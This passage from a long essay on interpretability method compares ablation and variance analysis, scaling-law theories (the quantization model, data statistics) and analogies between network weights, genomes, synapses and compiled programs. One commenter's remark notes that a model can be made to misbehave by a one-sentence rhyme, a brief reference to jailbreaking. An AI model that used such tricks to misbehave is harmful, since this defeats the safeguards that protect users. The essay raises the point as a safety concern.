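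Lewontin (2006) made this argument about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974. When two bricklayers build a wall side by side, counting each one's bricks shows how much each contributed. But when one worker only prepares the mortar that the other uses, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick doesn't show who contributed more. Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by asking how much of the *variation* in a trait comes from genes. Lewontin replied that this is a different question, and that its answer depends on which genes and environments are common in the population. Even if genes account for all the current variation in a trait, a new treatment could still change the trait completely. Shen and Feldman (2022) reviewed his argument in *Diversity and its causes* and judged that it remains valid.

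Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of gene and environment. The first three columns of the table above are the equivalent for A and B, and they stay the same no matter how common each row is.

Ablation has the same problem when its results are averaged across inputs, even though it is an intervention and not a correlation. If we switch A off on every input, the output copies B. When B is on half the time, the output is on 50% of the time both before and after the ablation, so A appears to do nothing. When B is on 10% of the time, the ablation reduces how often the output is on from 50% to 10%, so A appears crucial.

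Counting how many individual outputs change is better, because removing A changes half of them in both cases. But the same count for B drops from 50% to 10% because B is on less often. An average ablation score therefore depends on both the mechanism and the set of prompts. A small score may mean that a part does little, that the prompts rarely turn it on, or that its effects cancel out.

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, adds that a cause has no single strength even when effects don't interact. In his invented example, plants grow to an average of 80, 50 or 20 units with expensive, average or cheap fertiliser, and to 55, 50 or 45 depending on their breed. An analysis of variance scores fertiliser 36 times as high as breed. But suppose that a farmer can afford either a slightly better mix of fertilisers, which adds 3 units to the average height, or the best breed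 for every plant, which adds 5. The farmer should change the breed. Northcott defines the strength of a cause as

$$E(C_1\ \&\ W) - E(C_0\ \&\ W)$$

where $E$ is the effect, $C_1$ is the actual level of the cause, $C_0$ is the level we compare it with, and $W$ is everything else, held constant. In an ablation, $C_0$ is the replacement value and $W$ is the prompt and the rest of the network. This is another way to see why zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree without either being wrong.

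Lewontin allows one exception, which is when the effects of A and B simply add up. The difference A makes is then the same whatever B does, so a measurement on one set of inputs carries over to others. Transformers come close to this in one respect, because every head and neuron adds its output to a running total. But later neurons respond to that total non-linearly, and in self-repair the effect of removing one part depends on the others.

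### When a group of neurons is a mechanism

Neuroscientists often find that no single neuron represents a quantity precisely. For example, a neuron in the part of the brain that controls movement may respond to a wide range of reaching directions, but many such neurons together indicate the direction much more exactly, an arrangement called a population code.

Suppose four neurons prefer movement to the right, up, left and down. Each fires in proportion to how far the movement goes in its preferred direction, and stays silent if the movement goes in the opposite direction. For a movement at 30° above the horizontal to the right, the "right" neuron fires at 0.87, the "up" neuron at 0.5 and the others at 0. If we draw an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its activity, and join the arrows end to end, the line from start to finish points at 30°.

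A population code represents a direction through the pattern of activity across neurons, not through their average activity. At 60°, the "right" and "up" neurons swap values, so the average activity of the four is the same as before even though the direction has changed.

As with probes, finding a quantity in a group of neurons doesn't show that the rest of the system uses it. We can test this by changing the neurons without changing the quantity. For example, raising both "left" and "right" by 1 leaves the combined arrow pointing at 30°. If the arm still moves at 30°, and changes direction when we turn the arrow, the arrow's direction is a working part of the mechanism. If the arm changes direction when the neurons change but the arrow doesn't, the arrow was just a convenient way for researchers to read the neurons.

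Sometimes the explanation is how the activity of a group of neurons changes over time, which researchers call its dynamics. For example, two neurons might compete to make a decision. Their activities always add up to 10, and the difference between them doubles at each step until one reaches 10 and the other 0. If they start at 5.1 and 4.9, the difference grows from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4, and the first neuron wins at the next step. Lowering the first neuron by 0.3 at the start would make the other one win, but lowering it by the same amount after five steps would not change the winner.

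"The difference doubles" explains this better than a list of the activities at each step. It would work equally well for two groups of a thousand neurons, provided that only the difference between the groups mattered. It also meets Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition of a mechanism, since it describes organised parts, in this case groups, that regularly turn a starting condition into an outcome.

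Artificial networks have similar cases. Researchers could see the flat disc in the modular addition networks only when they examined neurons in groups, and Llama-3.1-8B seems to use whole subspaces for months and weekdays. Even though an account of such a subspace involves many neurons, it is mechanistic rather than merely statistical if intervening on the subspace has the effects the account predicts.

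### The case for a physics of learning

Simon and colleagues want a different kind of theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe how training moves a network's weights, much as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects. It would mainly use coarse statistics about whole networks and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute.

One of their best examples is about how sharply the error curves as the weights change. Each training step moves the weights downhill by the slope times a step size, $\eta$. In a valley shaped like a parabola with curvature $s$, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1 - \eta s$. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the multiplier is −1.5, so they end up further away after each step. This happens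 whenever the curvature is above $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

In experiments on three architectures, the curvature rose to about that boundary, $2/\eta$, and stayed there for every step size tried, without training breaking down. Theorists later explained that when the valley gets too steep, the weights swing from side to side, and the swinging pushes them towards flatter ground. This is a causal explanation with a precise prediction, and it doesn't refer to features or circuits. It assumes that every step uses the whole training set, which is not how companies train large models.

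The best-known laws of this kind are scaling laws. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. Within a family of models, it falls roughly as

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $E$ is a floor that no larger model can get below, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computing power. Each point on the curve averages over many inputs, and the curve itself runs across many networks. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.083 for six Pythia models, without a floor. At that rate, doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by about 6%, and halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many weights.

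Scaling laws help developers decide how large a model to train and on how much data. Related theory lets them tune the step size on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one. No circuit has been nearly as useful for planning a training run. Scaling laws also apply to models whose circuits nobody has mapped.

Simon and colleagues don't see learning mechanics as a replacement for circuit analysis. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They accept that their approach is too low-level to answer questions about meaning. Nobody can write a formula for distinguishing dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

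They hope instead that a theory of training could establish when interpretability's working assumptions hold, such as that features are directions or that only a few circuits matter on any one input. It could also explain why particular mechanisms form. They compare this to the role of evolution in biology, where knowing how an organ evolved helps explain how it works. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific things to explain, such as the circles in modular addition networks and the formation of induction heads.

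Much of this has not been achieved yet. Simon and colleagues list defining "feature" mathematically as an open problem, and they say nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. But the division of labour they propose is sensible, because the two fields mostly address different questions.

### What averages can miss

*Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay by a supporter of the physics approach, describes the search for features and circuits as biology. It argues that this search keeps adding to the complexity it was meant to reduce, with millions of features and an astronomical number of possible circuits. Physicists, by contrast, can describe a gas of countless molecules with a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature. The author hopes for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

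A commenter replied that AI safety often depends on the messy details. If someone can get a model to misbehave with a one-sentence rhyme, an account that averages over millions of weights to produce a single number is "by construction, blind to the event we need to prevent". The commenter also thought that a quantity is valuable only if people can use it to steer a model predictably and with few resources. The author answered that features and circuits are useful too, and that the second law of thermodynamics was meant to illustrate a general guiding principle, like the impossibility of perpetual motion.

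The commenter is right that averages can hide rare failures, but this is a problem for any approach that averages over inputs, whether mechanistic or population-level. If we score each conversation 0 or 1, and a model does something terrible in one conversation in a million, the average changes by 0.000001. Circuit studies often average too, and this hid the indirect-object circuit's failure to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's mistakes. A population-level study can also look at the worst cases instead of the mean, for example by estimating how often rare failures occur.

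The commenter also rightly noted that physics includes sudden changes as well as smooth regularities. Water, for example, freezes suddenly at a particular temperature. Sudden changes may also underlie the smooth scaling laws.

### Can separate skills add up to a smooth law?

Michaud and colleagues tried to derive scaling laws from discrete mechanisms. They proposed that predicting text requires a great many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful ones first, and larger models simply learn more of them. Finally, the frequencies follow a power law, so that the $k$-th most common quantum is useful on a fraction of inputs

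$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If each input needs just one quantum, and lacking it always costs the same, the avoidable loss is proportional to the share of inputs whose quantum is missing. For a model with the first $n$ quanta, that gives

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

For example, if $\alpha$ is 1, a model with the 10 most common quanta lacks what it needs on about 5.8% of inputs, and a model with 100 lacks it on about 0.6%. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the loss also falls as a power of model size, with the same exponent. If a model must see some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, the exponent for data is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. This account predicts how the two exponents are related, which makes it easier to refute.

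Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each required working out whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, and some subtasks were much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, at different network sizes and training times, but the average loss fell smoothly, which shows that discrete mechanisms can produce a smooth law.

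The pattern was less clear in language models, where the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a certain model size but the loss on most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrowed terms from genetics to suggest that the first kind of token is "monogenic", depending on one quantum, and the second "polygenic", depending on many. This would make gradual improvement consistent with the hypothesis, but a gradual learning process would also produce it. They acknowledged that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

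They also looked for quanta directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they calculated how a change in each weight would affect the loss, then grouped tokens with similar results. In one group, the tokens continued a numerical sequence. When they ranked the groups by size, size fell with rank with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the scaling law implied. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result fits the theory but would also fit quite different theories. The groups are also sets of examples, and nobody had traced the mechanism behind them.

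Since then, theorists have proved versions of the idea for several simplified problems, including the one with 500 subtasks. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the idea to motivate a scaling law for models that read the same text repeatedly, on the grounds that rereading doesn't supply new rare skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model accurately predicts the exponent for size but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the model for treating skills as independent, and notes that the quanta that researchers discover often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise.

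Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, drop the assumption of independence. In their version, the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa}{p}$$

where $p$ is how often examples require it and $\kappa$ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. A network that has to compute $x^8$, for instance, may find it much easier after learning to square numbers. A rare skill can then come before a common one. If $p$ is 0.1 and $\kappa$ is 1, the ratio is 10, while a skill with a $p$ of 0.5 and a $\kappa$ of 10 has a ratio of 20.

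In an experiment by Minniti and colleagues with 64 independent tasks, the drop in average loss lasted 22.6 times as long as the typical drop on a single task. They also trained networks on pairs of tasks in which one builds on the other. When both tasks appeared about equally often, networks learned the simpler one first. When the harder one appeared five times as often, they mostly learned it first, apparently by a more direct route. So the same pair of tasks can lead to different mechanisms, depending on how often each appears in training.

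A more serious challenge to the original model is that scaling laws can arise without any power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points. All the points were about equally common and had similar numbers of connections, so there was no long tail of rare skills. The loss still followed power laws in model size and data. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence for the quantization model, though the model could still be right about language, where power laws are common. It remains a how-possibly account of scaling in language models. To make it a how-actually account, researchers would have to identify quanta inside a language model independently of the loss curve, and show that changing their frequency in the training text changes when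 the language model learns them.

### Does the explanation lie in the data?

If the frequency of skills in the training text determines what a model learns, perhaps researchers should study the text instead of the network. The best evidence for this comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, who predicted how quickly loss falls with more data from two statistics of the text. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

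1. Tokens that are further apart are less strongly correlated. At a distance of $n$ tokens, the correlation is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$.
2. In a sample of $P$ tokens, chance produces false correlations of about $1/\sqrt{P}$. A model can learn only from real correlations stronger than that, so it can use context up to a distance proportional to $P^{1/(2\beta)}$.
3. More context makes the next token easier to predict. The avoidable uncertainty that remains is proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$.
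4. Putting these together, the avoidable loss is proportional to $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.

If $\beta$ were 1, four times as much text would double the distance over which a model can use context. With a $\gamma$ of 0.325, the value for a collection of simple children's stories, that doubling would reduce the avoidable loss by about 20%. The predictions closely matched the results for two types of transformer, on the stories and on Wikipedia articles.

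This argument doesn't involve circuits, but it relies on the assumption that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that assumption to fail for shallow networks, so even this law depends partly on the kind of network.

Some people go further and argue that studying weights and activations is close to hopeless. They think the world affects a network through the training text, and that nothing forces those effects to be concentrated in any one place inside the network. They argue that to understand a king, we should study the conflict between farmers and bandits that gave him his role, and that we would learn almost nothing from his molecules. Similarly, they think we should explain a model by tracing how different parts of the world shaped its training data.

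One reply is that a representation can be spread across many neurons and still have a simple description, as in population codes. Another is that training may favor representing related information together. If many predictions depend on whether a passage is about a king, one shared feature is more efficient than many partial copies. Researchers have also found such features, including one for gender. Removing it changes how likely a model is to write particular pronouns.

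Defenders of the data view answer that such a feature captures how people write about gender, not gender itself. That may be true, but it matters only if we want to explain the world. To explain which pronoun a model writes next, we need a feature for how people write. Defenders have a stronger point about longer outputs. A model produces text by repeatedly taking its own words as input, so an account of one pass through the network leaves out part of the process.

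Simon and colleagues think the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) agree that data shape a network's internal structure. They also point out that most methods for making AI systems behave well work by changing the training data. But they stress that two networks can do equally well on the same data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations.

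They illustrate why data alone may not settle the matter with a result from Bayesian statistics. Given $n$ examples, the theory favours whichever solution has the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average error and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Suppose an accurate solution has an error 0.01 lower than a simple one but a complexity 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, the accurate solution gains 10 from its lower error and loses 69 for its complexity, so the simple one wins. With 100,000 examples, it gains 1,000 and loses 115, so the accurate one wins. Both samples come from the same source, and someone who knew everything about that source would still need to know the sample size and the complexity of each solution for this kind of network. Ordinary training doesn't follow the Bayesian rule exactly, though Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider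 it a useful guide.

The modular addition networks are a more direct example. They all learned the same table of sums, so no one could have predicted from the table which networks would fail on certain sums when left with only one circle.

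## Are a network's weights like an organism's genome?

The weights of a modular addition network determine which sums it will get wrong, because the weights and the input together determine every number it computes. This is one reason people compare weights to DNA. In the analogy, weights are to a model's behaviour what DNA is to an organism's traits. Both are long lists of simple entries (numbers for weights, four chemical letters for DNA) that strongly influence something complicated, and nobody can easily tell from the list how they do it.

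People draw three conclusions from the analogy:

- Having the whole list is not the same as understanding it.
- Each behaviour depends on many entries, and each entry affects many behaviours.
- Nobody designed the list, because training or evolution produced it.

Any of these conclusions could be true of networks even if weights had little in common with DNA, so each needs evidence separate from the evidence for the analogy.

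### Reading every entry

Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy mainly to argue that having access to a network's weights does not mean understanding them. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that their book compares AI engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains more fully that scientists know a lot about cells and have linked particular genes to particular traits, but would struggle to predict from a person's DNA how that person will behave in a wide range of conditions. According to the summary, engineers know even less about how a model's weights relate to its behaviour.

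*A Full Description of an LLM*, on the book's website, makes a similar point without the comparison to DNA. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion weights, has a list of 16,384 weights for the word "right". Soares read the first 32 aloud in two minutes and four seconds. Reading all of them would take more than 17 hours, and he writes that he would then be "no wiser than before" about what the word means to the model.

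A network's weights can be informative to someone who knows which ones to compare. Olah's team learned how InceptionV1 detects curves partly from a small grid of weights. Reading the weights aloud would surely explain little, but that is a weak test of what one can learn from them, just as reciting a genome is a weak test of what one can learn from it.

A more important problem with the analogy is that predictions from DNA and predictions from weights fail for different reasons. Much of what shapes a person's behaviour isn't in their DNA. A newborn's genome doesn't determine which language the child will speak, for example. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) points out that even genetically identical animals raised in effectively identical environments develop differently. So someone who understood DNA perfectly would still often predict behaviour wrongly. A model's weights, however,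 already contain whatever it learned in training. Given the weights, the code, the prompt and any random choices of words, only one output is possible, and anyone with enough computing power can find it by running the model. People struggle to predict that output from the weights because the information is in a form they find very hard to understand.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that understanding doesn't require complete access. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they write that biologists understand organisms better than interpretability researchers understand AI, even though biologists can't read out the position of every atom. They acknowledge that biology is much older and has had far more funding. The comparison therefore shows that access doesn't guarantee quick progress, but we can't infer much from it about how far interpretability could get with similar time and money.

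### One set of instructions, used many times

*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021) uses the analogy to compare repeated structure in networks and animals. An image network like InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in a picture, which engineers call weight-tying. If a five-by-five grid of weights scans 50 × 50 positions, the network needs only 25 weights, instead of the 62,500 it would need if each position had its own. Olah compares this to segmentation, where an animal's body repeats similar units, as a centipede's does. In both cases a small number of weights or genes can produce a large structure, which presumably makes the structure easier to learn or evolve.

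Olah notes a major difference: evolution discovered segmentation, whereas people design the weight-tying in image networks. Transformers are closer to biology in this respect. They apply the same weights at every token but learn how tokens should interact, a little like cells that share DNA but take on different roles.

The comparison helps us decide how far an explanation extends. An explanation of how a curve detector works at one position in an image also covers every other position, because the weights are identical. In a transformer, however, identical weights don't guarantee an identical role, as the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit showed.

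Olah presents this as a rough note that readers should take "with a big grain of salt". The same note compares a whole model to a brain, an organism and a network of genes, and suggests, with a question mark, that the weights might be a body. Using several comparisons is fine in a collection of ideas, but mixing them in an argument would be a mistake, because a conclusion that follows if weights are DNA may not follow if they are a body.

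### Explaining the genome as a neural network

Mitchell and Cheney use the analogy in the other direction, to ask how a genome (an organism's complete DNA) can specify an animal. They think the usual metaphors are misleading. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to one part of the building, but DNA doesn't correspond to the body in this way. A computer program consists of explicit instructions that a machine carries out in order, and biologists haven't found such instructions in the genome.

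They propose instead that the genome holds a *generative model* of the organism, and they compare it to a variational autoencoder. If this kind of network is trained on pictures of horses, its encoder compresses each picture into a small set of numbers called latent variables, and its decoder turns those numbers back into a picture. After training, the decoder can also turn new numbers into pictures of horses that never existed. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA contains the latent variables, and embryonic development is the decoder. This would help explain why kittens differ from one another but are all recognisably cats, and why many changes to DNA do little harm.

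The proposal gives less support to the weights-as-DNA analogy than it first seems to. An autoencoder's latent variables are activations, whereas its weights belong to the encoder and decoder. Mitchell and Cheney do also describe genes as a network with weights, which are the strengths with which regulatory molecules bind to their targets, so DNA plays both roles in their account. They point out two further differences. An embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows, and each organism inherits its compressed model, whereas engineers train each new network from scratch. (Developers often do start from an existing model's weights, which is closer to inheritance.)

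Their account is most helpful on the question of spread-out effects. Most traits depend on many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and most variants affect several traits. One might expect this to make it impossible to breed for one trait without disturbing the others, but breeders manage it. A simple example shows how. Suppose two entries, $u$ and $v$, affect an animal's size and coat length as follows:

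$$\text{size} = u + v, \qquad \text{coat} = u - v$$

Changing either entry alone changes both traits, but raising both entries by 1 makes the animal bigger by 2 and leaves its coat unchanged. Similarly, people can adjust the age of a face in some image-generating networks without adding glasses or a beard. So even if every entry affects everything, an explanation in terms of *combinations* of entries may still be simple. Interpretability researchers who look for directions instead of single neurons rely on this possibility.

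In *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*, Philip Ball (2026) doubts that any technological metaphor will work for the genome. Genes make up barely 2% of its roughly 3 billion letters, and the harder question is what controls when cells use them. A molecule that switches a gene on in one type of cell may switch it off in another, depending on what else is present. How the DNA folds also matters, as do the chemical marks that cells attach to it. Ball writes that knowing the entire sequence "hasn't helped much". This seems too harsh for finding genes associated with traits, but fair for understanding how the genome works as a whole.

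If Ball is right, a network's weights should be easier to explain than DNA in one respect. Cells constantly refold and mark their DNA, so the same sequence can be available in one cell but not in another. A finished model's weights don't change in this way, so context affects only the activations, which researchers can record. Mixture-of-experts models are slightly more like cells because they use different weights for different tokens, but processing a token doesn't alter the weights.

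### Genome, synapses, body or program?

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggested comparing the genome to code written before training rather than to the network's weights. Turner was asking whether genes could directly make people afraid of death. They would have to build a circuit that detects thoughts about death, but people learn the concept of death, and it probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain. Someone who wanted an AI to value trees would have a similar problem, because before training they could not write code to find the network's concept of a tree.

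Genes can hard-wire some reactions, such as those to signals from the eyes, because the nerve cells involved are in predictable places. Turner thinks genes specify most of the adult brain only indirectly, much as people specify a trained network through a training algorithm and a dataset. On this view, the training set-up is the closest thing to a genome, and the weights correspond to synapses, the connections between nerve cells that change as a brain learns. A finer comparison could match the training code to the genome and the dataset to a lifetime of experience.

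In 2022, Turner estimated a 3% to 8% chance that genes can detect several interesting thoughts of this kind. Turner raised the estimate to 30% in 2024, after researchers developed gradient routing, a training method that can roughly control where in a network something is learned. This doesn't undermine the comparison between weights and synapses, because even if genes can direct some learning to particular areas of the brain, the synapses still store what the brain learns there.

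Another difference is that weights accumulate experience, as synapses do, while genomes mostly do not. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation collectively perform many billions of steps of learning, and that the results are lost when they die. Only a slight shift in the balance of inherited traits remains. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, instead builds each step on the results of the last.

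In one kind of AI, however, the genome analogy is almost exact. A genetic algorithm tests a population of networks, copies the weights of the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. If the networks don't learn in any other way, their weights are inherited, mutated and selected much as DNA is. Midler and Vazquez (2026) contrast this with their own model, in which evolution sets only a network's starting condition and learning does the rest. Their model seems closer to how animals with brains work. Under it, the genome would correspond to the weights before training, which in a language model are random numbers.

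#### The genomic bottleneck

The difference in size also counts against the genome analogy. Each letter of DNA is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the human genome's 3 billion letters come to about 750 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, listing them would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times the size of the genome. The genome therefore can't list the brain's connections and must contain more compact rules for growing them. A rule such as "connect each cell to its ten nearest neighbours" takes up one line but can specify billions of connections. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

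A language model's weights don't have to pass through such a bottleneck. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the human genome, and gradient descent can adjust every weight directly. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* defends a close comparison between training and evolution but concedes that size is a point against it. In discussing model size, Yudkowsky and Soares's *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* compares weights with synapses and says current models have about 1% as many weights as the brain has synapses.

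The weights compress the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 128,256. Specifying each token takes about 17 bits, so the text comes to roughly 33 terabytes, about 40 times the size of the weights. This makes the weights more like a summary of experience than a compact recipe for building something larger.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection strongly favours simple solutions because it has to fit everything into a small genome, while gradient descent can store vast numbers of separate patterns. Their "wild guess" is that Llama 3.1 405B consists mostly of relatively shallow memorised patterns that overlap and interact, along with some deeper structures. If so, there may be no short set of rules behind its weights, and an explanation of them might have to be long. They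 also warn against generic biological analogies and recommend using even narrow ones with care, which applies to their own comparison with DNA.

#### Bodies and compiled programs

Olah suggests that a network's weights are like an organism's body, which would make interpretability researchers like early anatomists. Researchers find distinctive patterns of weights in some layers, which might be like tissues, and groups of parts that specialise in one task, which might be like organs. Early anatomists could describe such structures long before they knew what they did. If the weights are like a body, they grew during training, so someone who wants to know why they have a certain structure has to study training, as a biologist would study development.

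Elhage and colleagues' comparison with a compiled program again treats the weights as instructions. A compiler turns readable source code into a string of ones and zeros for a processor to run, and a reverse engineer tries to recover the source code from that string. In this analogy, the weights are the string, the network's architecture is the processor, and the activations are the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs.

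The analogy to a compiled program fits experiments on networks very well, because both a program and a finished model are complete, and people can copy them exactly and run them again. The analogy is weaker when it comes to source code. A reverse engineer knows that somebody once wrote a readable version of the program, with named variables and separate functions, but nobody wrote one for a network. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point when they object to calling Llama "open-source", since Meta has no human-readable source to release. The analogy therefore assumes part of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi tried to prove, that the network contains an explanation for researchers to extract. Programs are also more fragile than genomes and networks, which usually tolerate small changes, whereas one wrong bit can crash a program.

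| Weights as… | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| A genome | Every copy of a finished model has the same fixed list, and small changes are often harmless | A genome is far smaller than what it helps to build, and contains little of what an individual learns |
| Synapses | Both store what a system has learned, spread over a vast number of connections | A finished model's weights stop changing, and anyone can copy them exactly |
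| A body | Both have structure that people can describe before they understand it | Bodies grow new parts, while training usually adjusts a fixed number of weights |
| A compiled program | Both are complete, and people can copy and rerun them | A program has source code that somebody wrote |

Weights seem most like synapses in how they arise and what they contain, and most like a compiled program in what researchers can do with them after training. They closely resemble a genome only in being a fixed list, shared by every copy, that influences behaviour in ways that are hard to work out from the list.

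### Which conclusions still hold?

Having access to a network's weights isn't the same as understanding them, whether we compare weights to a genome, synapses or a compiled program. Researchers have had complete access to Qwen3-8B's weights since Alibaba released them, and they still can't say what neuron 271 of layer 7 does in an ordinary run. We also can't use the genome analogy to estimate how difficult the problem is. Geneticists fail to predict a person's behaviour partly because they lack information, so their failure is no guide to how well researchers could predict a model's behaviour from its weights.

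Researchers have to measure whether effects are spread over many entries for each behaviour. Sloan's *how the universe stores information* compares a gene that does different things in different contexts with a weight that does the same, and equates this with superposition. But a weight can have many uses without superposition. If a neuron has one clear meaning, the weights that feed into it still contribute every time that meaning is relevant, whether the text is a recipe or a legal contract.

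Whether a behaviour counts as localised also depends on whether one counts neurons or weights. The six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an" are a tiny part of Llama-3.1-8B, but each has 12,288 weights, so even this unusually concentrated behaviour involves about 74,000 weights. Someone counting weights might call it widely distributed, even though it involves only six neurons. In genetics, too, some single mutations have large effects although most variants have tiny ones, so even a perfect analogy wouldn't settle the matter.

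Training produces a network's weights without anyone designing them, but people choose the architecture, the data and the measure of success. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Kraus similarly notes that no engineer could pause evolution to check its progress, add clever test cases and make changes. Breeding seems the better comparison, since breeders choose which traits to select for without choosing the genes that produce them.

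Something nobody designed can still be orderly. Mitchell and Cheney cite work suggesting that evolution tends to produce separate modules when connections are costly and when different parts of the environment vary independently. Nobody designed the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but people managed to understand them. How much of a large language model is similarly orderly is an open question, and we can't settle it just by knowing that the model came from training.

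### Experiments that geneticists cannot run

Olah counts access to all the weights as one of interpretability's main advantages over neuroscience. The advantage over genetics is less obvious, because geneticists can also read, copy and edit DNA. But they can't rerun an organism's life. To find out what one letter of a mouse's DNA does, they can edit it and breed mice with the change. The edited mice will also differ from the others by chance, so geneticists have to compare averages across many mice.

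A researcher can run a prompt through a network, change one weight, and run the same prompt again. If neither the choice of words nor the computer's arithmetic is random, any difference in the output is due to that change. The researcher can record every activation to see where the difference arose, then restore the weight and try another. This is about as close as science gets to an ideal intervention in Woodward's sense, with everything else held constant.

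Researchers can also rerun training from a different random starting point or with different data. Olah and colleagues did this with toy networks to identify interference weights. Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution would almost certainly produce different results if it restarted from something like a jellyfish, but nobody can rerun evolution to check. For the largest models, rerunning training is possible only in principle. Training Llama 3.1 405B took around 38 trillion trillion calculations, so most experiments of this kind use small networks.

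Even a finished model has too many possible edits to try. Testing each of Llama's 405 billion weights separately, at one second per test, would take nearly 13,000 years and cover only one prompt. It would also miss any effect that appears only when two or more weights change together. Researchers therefore need to group weights into larger parts before they start editing, and the experiments can show whether they chose the right groups.

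## Are neurons, features and circuits like genes?

Geneticists usually explain traits in terms of genes rather than individual letters of DNA. A gene is a stretch of DNA, often thousands of letters long, that has identifiable effects. If a network contains anything similar, it is more likely to be a neuron, a feature or a circuit than a single weight. Researchers have compared these parts to genes in several ways, and the value of each comparison depends on what it predicts about networks.

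### One gene, several effects

A gene is pleiotropic if it affects several apparently unrelated traits. Olah briefly compares pleiotropy to polysemanticity in the 2021 note on biology and deep learning, and suggests only that people who study one might learn from the other. One useful lesson is that something can have several effects without having several functions.

People with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria lack a working enzyme that turns one amino acid, phenylalanine, into another, tyrosine. Without treatment, phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain. People with the disorder also tend to have pale skin and hair, partly because the body makes pigment from tyrosine. The gene for this enzyme therefore affects both intelligence and hair colour through a single function. Other genes have two functions. In ducks, for example, one protein works as an enzyme in many tissues and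 also forms part of the lens of the eye.

Some neurons seem to have one job with several uses, while others seem to have more than one job. The neuron that adds "John" on prompts about a password tool and about the fourth Gospel does the same job in both cases. Tigges and colleagues describe another neuron that mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. So if ablating a neuron harms two unrelated behaviours, that alone doesn't show the neuron is polysemantic.

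*An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) describes a more diffuse kind of pleiotropy, in which a genetic variant can affect several traits because the same cells, and therefore the same network of interacting genes, influence all of them. Something similar happens in transformers. They rescale the running list of numbers before producing an output, so removing almost any part of the model slightly changes the score of every word.

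The comparison can also mislead. Pleiotropy concerns what a gene affects, whereas researchers usually call a neuron polysemantic because of what activates it, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition has no obvious counterpart in genetics. If a network puts unrelated features on one neuron merely because they don't interfere, then, as Cammarata points out, knowing which features share the neuron is almost useless. A gene's effects, by contrast, go together for reasons that biologists can hope to find in chemistry or development. Researchers could test whether a network's groupings are arbitrary by retraining it from different random starting points. If they are, cat faces should share a neuron with different things each time, but if the groupings reflect a common shape or job, some pairs should recur.

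### Is ablation like a gene knockout?

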